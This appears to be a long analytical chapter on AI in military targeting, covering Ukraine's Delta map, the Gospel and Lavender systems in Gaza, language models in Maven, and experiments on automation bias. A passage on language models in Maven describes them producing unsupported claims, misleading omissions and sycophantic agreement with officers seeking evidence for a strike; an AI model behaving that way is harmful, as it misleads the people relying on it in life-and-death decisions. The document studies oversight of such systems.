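Missing data is hardest to notice because it has no symbol. The detector described earlier finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. If it examines a vehicle and raises no alarm, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher fall by a factor of about ten. If no sensor has examined the vehicle, the odds do not change, but the map is blank in both cases. A blank map also does not show whether any sensor has checked the warehouse for the family sheltering there.

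Counting sources does not show how well they support an estimate, since a label reading "two sources" might describe two clear photographs or two rumours. Graf distinguishes how much each sensor contributes to an estimate from how well the sensors together establish it, because two sensors can contribute equally when both provide almost no information.

### Delta, Ukraine's shared picture

Ukraine's armed forces have had to deal with these problems during a war. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began building Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is a Pentagon plan to link all its forces' sensors and commands). The defence ministry took Delta over in 2023. On 6 August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at all levels of the forces and said it would become "the only source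 for all data exchange", Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*. Delta has more than 200,000 users, according to a BBC figure repeated in TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*.

Soldiers could enter Russian positions on the early map, but verification was weak, and inaccurate entries accumulated until commanders found it hard to tell which equipment and locations were genuine, TechRadar reports. The developers later added about 350 surveillance cameras, satellite intelligence and reconnaissance reports. By the time of CSIS's study, almost three years into the full-scale war, centres in eight cities along the front were combining drone, satellite, camera and ground reports.

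Each object on the map now has a classification, an image and information about its source, and users can contact the person who reported it. This is a simple and strong form of provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what it was derived from. An officer who sees two reports of a launcher can call both observers and may learn that one was repeating what the other had told him. But officers can check only the few most important entries this way, because military personnel add information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, or about 20,000 a day. Many of these entries presumably describe the same tank or trench on different days, so the software or its users still have to match them. Delta's video software, Avengers, adds to the volume. The ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week and could tell decoys from real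 targets, but CSIS gives no error rate.

Delta keeps all its data permanently, so analysts can follow a position over months and investigators can reconstruct what was on the map on a given day. This also means the map must show how old its information is. New imagery helps planners check an old symbol against a recent picture of the ground. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *See more, plan more precisely*, units added more than 1,700 orthophotos (drone photographs corrected to a common coordinate system and scale) in July 2026 alone, and Delta notifies users when new images of an area they have selected arrive.

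When everyone uses a single system, one correction can reach every headquarters, but a false entry can spread just as widely, and there is no separate picture to compare it with. When CSIS studied Delta, the single picture was still incomplete. Delta shared data with Kropyva, a system popular with artillery units, but the two were not fully integrated. Delta's servers are abroad, where they are safe from Russian missiles, so a unit with a poor connection may have trouble getting the current picture. Starlink satellite links have eased this problem.

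Sharing with allies makes it harder to trace reports. In 2024 the Ukrainian team showed at a NATO exercise that it could exchange the full operational picture with allied systems, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. Allies need this to avoid firing on one another, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises against exchanging whole pictures where stations could send only new measurements. If Poland's picture already contains a Ukrainian report, Ukraine should not count that report as Polish confirmation. Germany's planned use of Delta avoids this problem. Under a letter of intent announced in November 2026, Germany will get the software without Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*. Germany will have to build and verify its own picture.

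### Design rules for a shared picture

Every item should keep a record of its provenance whenever it is copied or merged, including at least the original observation, its date and the steps people or software took to derive the current entry. The software can then recognise two entries with a common origin and count them once. It can also recalculate the picture without a given source. If removing one informant's reports makes a target disappear, the commander should know that before approving a strike. A coded identifier can show that two reports have the same origin without showing who supplied them, which would partly answer intelligence services that will object that they cannot reveal their sources.

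Items also need expiry dates suited to what they describe, perhaps minutes for a truck and a year or two for a building. Expiry should prompt a new check, not delete the record, and its effect should differ for military and civilian labels. Once a "barracks" label expires, staff should no longer treat it as sufficient grounds for an attack. But a "school" label should stay in force until someone has shown that the building's use has changed. Otherwise the building would lose its protection just because nobody had updated a file.

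The map should show where sources disagree and where coverage is missing. A site with conflicting reports could have a split or hatched symbol that opens those reports when clicked. Shading could mark ground that no suitable sensor has examined within a set period, so that an unshaded area with no symbols means a recent search found nothing.

Experiments give some support to showing uncertainty. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had volunteers decide whether to pay for salting roads before cold nights. Those given estimates of the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions overall and trusted the forecast more. In a more military task, Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, asked people to identify radar contacts as friendly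 or hostile. People shown icons blurred according to the uncertainty, without numbers, did as well as those shown numerical probabilities, and better on some measures. But these were laboratory tasks, and conditions are very different in a headquarters under fire with thousands of symbols on its map. Showing uncertainty also helps only if the estimate of it is sound. If double counting makes a display give a site a 50 per cent chance when the true figure is 9 per cent, the display may do more harm than one with no number, because it appears to have allowed for doubt already.

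The main objection is clutter. If every symbol carried a date, a source list and an error estimate, users would have more to read and might miss an urgent change. Trabucco and Larsen warn that the volume of data can overwhelm human oversight. Hiding the detail behind a click keeps the map clean, but people in a hurry may never open it. A reasonable compromise is for the map to show only warnings that could change a decision, such as a stale record, a single origin or a conflict between sources, and to keep the rest one click away. When someone proposes a symbol as a target, the system should open the full record automatically. Clutter is a much weaker objection at that point because the staff are considering one object instead of thousands.

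## How software turns a picture into a list of recommended targets

Once a headquarters has a common operational picture, staff or software must choose which objects to propose for attack, in what order, and with which weapons. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, which relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes how an American headquarters does this. An intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer then matches targets to available munitions, and planners turn the result into orders for units.

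### Policy choices inside the software

Software can nominate targets using a rule or a learned score. Under a rule, it might propose every radar that has transmitted in the past day and is at least 500 metres from a no-strike site. With a learned score, a model compares each object or person with past examples and outputs a number, and the software proposes everything above a cut-off. It is harder for a lawyer to examine and object to a score than a rule. In both cases, someone has to choose a number, either the distance or the cut-off, and the sensor data can't be used to determine whether 500 metres is enough.

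Ranking involves the same kind of choice. Suppose the software has two ways to strike the truck beside the warehouse. A jet overhead could drop a large bomb in 5 minutes, with an estimated six civilian casualties. A drone with a small missile would need 25 minutes, with an estimate of one. The software gives each option a penalty and puts the lowest first:

penalty = minutes of delay + *k* × expected civilian casualties

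The weight *k* is the number of minutes' delay that planners would accept to spare one person.

| Weight *k* | Jet | Drone | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 28 | Jet |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | Drone |

The order changes at *k* = 4. These figures are invented, and a real system would use more than two factors. But an officer who sees the jet at the top of the screen may not know that its rank depends on a weight. CSIS reports that Maven's algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for a strike, but does not give the weights.

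A permitted level of civilian harm works as a filter. Suppose the jet strike is expected to kill 14 civilians and the other option none. A limit of five removes the jet from the list, while a limit of 15 keeps both options. Unless the ranking also counts casualties, the two then look equally acceptable.

Officers have always made these trade-offs, often without stating them. Writing the weights down lets a headquarters inspect them, apply them consistently and show them to an investigator later. As with detection thresholds, this works only if the responsible officers set the weights and record each change.

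### The Gospel

The fullest public accounts of software that nominates targets come from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. One such system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets. A Washington Post investigation of it, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous.

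The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had long kept a "target bank" of precise coordinates. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it current, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. The Gospel made the first part much faster. It draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The Gospel produces a set of coordinates, which an analyst vets and a senior officer then adds to the bank.

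Finding a buried launcher is close to the object detection described earlier. Other targets on the Gospel's lists depend much more on policy. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing media reports, says that these include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. An algorithm may work out where a militant's family lives, but only a commander can decide that the home is a target. Seven current and former intelligence officials spoke to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call for the first investigation of the system, and a former officer described the result as a "mass assassination factory", according to Common Dreams. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the army's view that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing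 civilian casualties.

The Post also found that, although an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, the reports that reached senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. This mattered because an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software missed slang and did worse than a human officer would have. Hamas members often used *batikh*, watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

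Planning follows nomination. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, reports that another Israeli system, Fire Factory, was first used in combat in 2021 and analysed large amounts of data to speed up the planning of air strikes.

### Lavender

Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the Lavender program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in the rest of the population.

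In a 2023 lecture, an officer from the army's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, described a tool of this kind. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a similar tool, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data describe people labelled as militants and a much larger group with no labels. The unlabelled group includes civilians and unidentified militants, so the model has no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from.

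The characteristics are also weak evidence. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 suggests looking for membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of phone and frequent changes of address. The last two might mean something in peacetime, but after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, ordinary families were also moving house and borrowing phones. This distribution shift would tend to raise civilians' scores. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant once owned. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative".

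The cut-off changed with the demand for targets. A senior officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list held 37,000 people at its peak, but the same officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the cut-off.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. The 90 per cent figure is a precision, as the term was used earlier. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. Sampling error is a minor problem, since a sample of 300 would put the true figure between roughly 87 and 93 per cent. Two others are larger. The result applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample,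 and precision normally falls as the threshold is lowered. "Affiliation with Hamas" is also broader than membership of its military wing.

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put the military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. As a rough check, even if all 30,000 had been on a list of 37,000, they would have made up only about 81 per cent of the names. The list also covered Islamic Jihad, which those estimates leave out, so the true ceiling was higher, and the estimates are uncertain. Still, it is hard to assume that the 90 per cent figure held when the list was at its peak.

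On these accounts, human review caught few of the errors. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and told The Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A tracking tool known as "Where's Daddy?" then alerted operators when a marked person entered the family home. For junior militants the army preferred unguided bombs, which can bring down a whole building, because it didn't want to use expensive ones on them. Two sources said that in the early weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and Abraham reports that on several occasions it authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. Software can apply such a limit to thousands of cases, but people set and changed it. Another source told The Guardian that the limit went up and down, and was once as low as five.

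Estimates of how many civilians were present also had weaknesses. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, a soldier told the Post, analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that figure by the number estimated to live there. A result of 25 per cent or less turned a traffic light green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If half the people still there had flat batteries, a district that was half full would appear a quarter full. Young children without phones would not be counted. A district average is also a poor guide to how many people are in any one building. If 100 of 400 residents remain, all 100 may be sheltering in the same building.

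### The army's denials and later reporting

The IDF rejected much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike, and that most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided.

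The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the officer said of people scored by their similarity to known militants, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The rest of the statement mostly describes what procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did, so both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

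The Post's later investigation differs from the first account on two points. It reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, compared with 20 seconds in the first account. It also describes a corroboration rule, whereas Abraham's sources said officers had no duty to check independently. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of intelligence produced by people, and the army cut this to one when the war began. But the Post was also told that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and that at times the only check was that the target was male. The two accounts may describe different units and weeks, and the longest reviews may have concerned buildings.

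RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. The accounts of loose checking are still fairly strong evidence, because two investigations reported them and several of the people who spoke had done the work themselves. The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence because it comes from the same anonymous officers, and no one has published how the army drew the sample or what it counted as correct.

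### Language models in Maven

Since late 2024, the Maven Smart System has also included large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Anthropic supplied the first, Claude, and has since fallen out with the Pentagon over terms of use.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the imagery agency, told Manson that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An analyst might ask which vehicle parks have filled up this week and get a sentence instead of a map with 4,000 boxes. Batir said the models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe tools that analyse documents users upload, and assistants that draw on an organisation's own information.

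Accounts differ on whether Claude recommends targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to Defense One, Claude makes no direct recommendations and mainly helps other modules work together. The difference may matter little to an officer, who would still receive a ranked list if Claude only passed the request to a ranking module and worded the answer. But anyone looking for the cause of an error would need to know which component chose the order.

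Language models make errors that a detector doesn't. They compose text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so they can produce a fluent sentence that no source supports, an error engineers call hallucination. A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. If nine reports mention trucks at the warehouse and a tenth says that families moved in on Tuesday, a summary of "repeated truck activity" omits the most important fact. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, makes this worse when an officer asks for evidence that the warehouse is a depot. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that the American military knows of these problems but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

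Linking each sentence of a summary to its source would expose many fabricated claims, because readers could check whether the source supports them. Links would help less with omissions. To discover that a summary left out one of ten reports, someone has to read all ten, which uses up the time the summary saved. A reasonable compromise is to let staff search and sort reports with a language model, but require them to read the originals once an object becomes a proposed target.

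By 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had gone beyond planning fully automatic products, at least for some imagery, as its "machine-generated GEOINT" label, mentioned earlier, shows. It is unclear how widely commanders now receive such products, or whether any are written assessments by language models. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One, so these products do not mean that strikes happen without human approval.

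### What the output figures count

Officials and journalists cite large numbers for these systems, and the numbers count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year, then 100 a day | New Gaza targets produced before and after the Gospel, according to a former Israeli chief of staff | NZ Herald |
| 37,000 | People marked by Lavender at its peak | Abraham |
| More than 22,000 | Targets struck in Gaza by mid-December 2023, from all sources | OPB |
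| About 20 people against more than 2,000 | Staff in an American targeting cell, in exercises in 2023–24 and in the 2003 Iraq war | CSIS |
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Targets Maven could process before and after language models | GZERO Media |
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in Iran in the first 24 hours | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 | Targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days | Klare |

CSIS says that the 20 people of the 18th Airborne Corps, working in an exercise, matched the performance of the larger cell used in the 2003 war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American history, but CSIS gives no error rate for either group. The saving in staff is still impressive, but soldiers in an exercise face no real civilians and no enemy trying to deceive them.

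The figure of 5,000 comes from Manson. "Process" could mean anything from displaying a possible target to preparing it for approval. An unnamed official in her book says language models made targeting five times as fast, but this is probably the same claim, so it adds no independent support.

The first day in Iran is also weaker evidence about the speed of decisions than it seems. Staff build target databases before a war starts, so a force can strike 1,000 targets in a day after spending weeks or months choosing them. CSIS says that daily total is ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show the calculation. Over 38 days, strikes averaged about 340 a day, far below 5,000. The limit at that stage was presumably aircraft, munitions or approvals rather than a lack of candidate targets.

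### Whether speed leaves more time for care

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". It is plausible that decisions improve, since analysts can use the time saved on assembling data to look for reasons not to strike. With 5,000 candidate targets for 340 strikes, a commander can also pick the clearest cases and leave the doubtful ones. Supporters add that a faster campaign may be shorter. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that finding and removing enemy capabilities sooner would mean fewer casualties.

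All of this assumes that the number of strikes doesn't grow to use up the time saved. If it does, total harm can increase even when each target is chosen with more care. For example, if better information halves the share of strikes that are wrong from 10 to 5 per cent, but the number of strikes rises from 100 to 300, wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 15.

Gaza is the best evidence that the number of targets does grow. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the target bank ran low early in the war, and that AI refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without pause. One officer told The Guardian that when an attack fell through, he moved on, because "the targets never end". Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who still thinks Western armies must adopt these tools, told the Post that the tools changed the pace of war but probably not the quality of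 decisions.

The software did not cause this alone. Commanders had decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, and to accept more civilian deaths. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the destruction resulted from concerted human decisions. Without Lavender, an army with the same orders might have bombed fewer homes because it had fewer names, or just as many based on worse information. Fewer bombings seem more likely, since Abraham's sources said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war and so did not know who they were.

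An army that says it uses the time saved by software to check targets more carefully could support that claim by publishing the share of nominations its staff reject, and how that share changes as nominations increase. If nominations increase tenfold and reviewers still reject the same share, they may be keeping up. If the share falls towards zero, either the software has become very good or people have stopped checking. A later audit of a random sample of approved targets could show which.

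## When people trust machine advice too much or too little

Reviewers who stop checking what software proposes may be showing automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. For example, an analyst might never look at a launcher under netting because the software drew no box around it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a hay baler that the software has labelled a launcher. Some people make these errors because they never look at the contrary evidence, while others see it and still follow the machine's advice.

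Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, an officer might trust her own reading of blurred images over the software's, even though the software has proved more accurate.

Many writers on military AI regard automation bias as the main danger. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight of targeting. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats over-reliance as a bigger risk than the technology itself. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal scholars often assume automation bias without evidence, and suggests that people may be warier of machines when lives are at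 stake. Until recently, almost nobody had tested either view on soldiers.

### Why a reliable system's mistakes are hard to catch

People make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. There are good reasons to expect this, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call it a paradox in *What is Human in Judgment?*

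One reason people trust machine advice too much is that checking it takes time. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, even a perfect reviewer will spend more than three hours, on average, to find each mistake. She will soon learn that checks rarely turn anything up, and under pressure she will probably shorten them.

Another reason applies even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Suppose that software is right 99 per cent of the time about whether a vehicle is military, a reviewer working alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the software is right are

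(0.99 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90) = 11 to 1

She should therefore defer, although in one disagreement out of 12 she will give up a correct answer. If the software were right only 60 per cent of the time, the odds would be 6 to 1 in her favour. So deferring to good software isn't always a bias, and telling reviewers to trust themselves more could cause more mistakes. To catch the rare error, a reviewer needs information the software lacked, or a way to recognise the conditions in which it tends to fail.

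Better software can reduce the number of mistakes while making each one harder to catch. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 recommendations.

| Software accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Share reviewers catch | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 99% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

An army that upgrades its software expects the result in the middle row if it assumes its reviewers will stay as alert as before. But the reviewers may become less alert, which would lead to the result in the bottom row.

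### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

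Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then identified ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also said that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned four correct and four incorrect versions of the advice, so about half of it was wrong, however they described the adviser. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice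 and could not change their answer.

The table shows how often people changed their answers.

| Trials counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All advised trials, from the paper's summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Overall rate given in the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Advice from an "AI" | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Advice from a "human analyst" | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Adviser described as tested (high confidence) | 11.7% | 8.5% |
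| Adviser described as still in testing (low confidence) | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Neither group showed a statistically significant difference in how it responded to AI and human advice. But cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible only if the claim of testing is true. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, and cadets responded to it anyway. A supplier's exaggerated claim might influence them similarly.

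Kahn and colleagues don't explain why the overall rates in their tables are about twice those in their text. Including the trials without advice wouldn't explain the gap, because it would lower the table figures only to about 20 and 12 per cent. For the rates in the text, they probably counted only some changes of answer but divided by all the trials. For instance, they may have left out changes made after correct advice, which was about half of all advice, or changes away from an answer that the adviser had just confirmed. On either set of figures, the public changed their answers 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as the cadets, so the comparison between the groups holds, although the absolute rates are much less certain.

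### Changes of mind that helped and changes that hurt

To separate changes that corrected a mistake from those that created one, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide. Members of the public switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0 per cent. Cadets did so in 20 of 516, or 3.9 per cent.

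These rates make the error look rarer than it was. The totals of 1,592 and 516 match the number of easier trials with any AI advice, but the error was possible only when the advice was wrong. If half the advice was wrong, the public followed wrong advice in about 18 per cent of the trials where they received it, and cadets in about 8 per cent. The paper's statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures: 18.2 per cent for the public (margin of error 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

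The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of the public's trials and 44.4 per cent of the cadets'. Since only about half the trials had correct advice, both groups would have rejected about 90 per cent of it. The researchers probably counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone who was right from the start, and whose adviser agreed, would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in a first answer. But if it also includes people who agreed with the adviser, it can't support their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias, or that it was equally common in both groups.

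The same counts give a rough estimate of how many mistakes the advice corrected, assuming exactly half of it was right. Members of the public corrected about 78 mistakes and created 143, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. Cadets corrected about 29 and created 20. Their small gain is uncertain, because chance variation in the share of correct advice could move the cadets' figure by ten or more in either direction. The public's loss is probably too large to be due to chance.

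The groups also differed in skill. Before any advice arrived, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Cadets therefore had more correct answers that advice could overturn, which makes their low number of new errors more impressive. People who are guessing have good reason to accept help from an adviser described as thoroughly tested, so some of the public's apparent bias was a reasonable response to that false description.

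Defense One (2026) gave some of the credit to West Point's teaching about AI, but the experiment did not test that teaching. Cadets did know more about AI, scoring an average of 0.53 out of 1 on the knowledge questions, compared with 0.27 for the public. Yet when Kahn and colleagues accounted for AI background, trust in AI, practice results, age and sex, being a cadet still predicted fewer errors and AI background did not. The cadets' advantage may come from military training in general, from the academy's selection of students, or from taking the survey more seriously. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused it.

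The survey also differed greatly from work in a headquarters. The cadets were about 23 years old on average and had not yet served as officers. They looked at simple pictures for a few seconds, without fatigue, fear or any chance of killing someone. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. The design also excluded errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice. Above all, ten rounds with an adviser that is wrong half the time can't show how a reviewer's attention changes after months with one that is nearly always right.

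### The nine-country study

The earlier survey is more informative about how knowledge affects trust, because it covered a much wider range of people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, South Korea, Japan, Australia and the United States. Participants changed 23 per cent of the 80,158 answers on which they received advice. They changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as tested. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

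Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for people at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI are impressed by it but don't yet understand its limits. The estimate for the top of the index is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

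Some changes of answer are improvements, so how often people change their answers doesn't measure bias. Horowitz and Kahn therefore also looked at people who had done poorly during practice and later changed an answer to match the AI's. Around half of these changes corrected a mistake among people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is better evidence for the value of knowledge than the curve is, because it shows people telling good advice from bad.

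### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

Unlike the two aircraft surveys, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, asked participants whether they would approve an attack, using a replica of a real targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information removed this difference, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

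The result counts against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. It shows algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as reliable as the officers. If it wasn't, the participants were right to be more cautious. In experiments for the Australian Army Research Centre, which realistically simulated decisions about lethal force, participants may even have given the data from an advisory tool no weight.

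These findings seem to conflict with the accounts from Gaza, in which officers approved names from Lavender after about 20 seconds. But participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, face no demand for more targets, and choose for themselves how much to trust the software. Abraham's sources said the army had approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if standing procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the excess trust comes from a decision by senior commanders, not from a bias in the operator. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little to correct this.

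### USS Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them, but the ship's recordings later showed it climbing. This suggests the crew misread the data at least as much as they distrusted the machine, so the case fits the definition of algorithm aversion only loosely.

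In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and from missiles. They describe a chain of human and technical failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose standard practice was to use the automated settings by default.

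A rule that crews should trust the machine might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and a rule that they should trust their own judgement would have had the opposite problem. Both crews needed a way to find out, within minutes or less, which source was wrong. On the Vincennes, someone could have compared successive altitude readings. The Patriot crew's system showed an incoming missile, so the crew needed evidence from outside that system, such as another radar's track or a flight plan, and time to get it.

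### Training, deciding first, prompts and explanations

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends better training, design and procedures after studying accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences. Such cases can show where a safeguard was missing, but not how well a new one would work. Researchers can test that only with experiments in which some people get the safeguard and others do not, and few of these have involved soldiers.

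Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The West Point cadets made fewer errors, but they were not randomly assigned to training. The nine-country curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm by moving people from wariness to the overconfident middle of the curve. If so, a course should teach when and how a particular system fails, and test whether students can spot those failures.

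Having people decide before they see the advice should help, since they can then compare the machine's answer with their own. Both aircraft surveys had everyone do this, so they cannot show how much it helped. They do show that it isn't enough, because members of the public still gave up correct answers in about 18 per cent of the trials with wrong advice. The method is also hard to apply to a system like Maven, where the software has often drawn a box around the object before anyone looks. Once someone has proposed the object as a target, though, an analyst could still judge the unmarked image before seeing the marked one.

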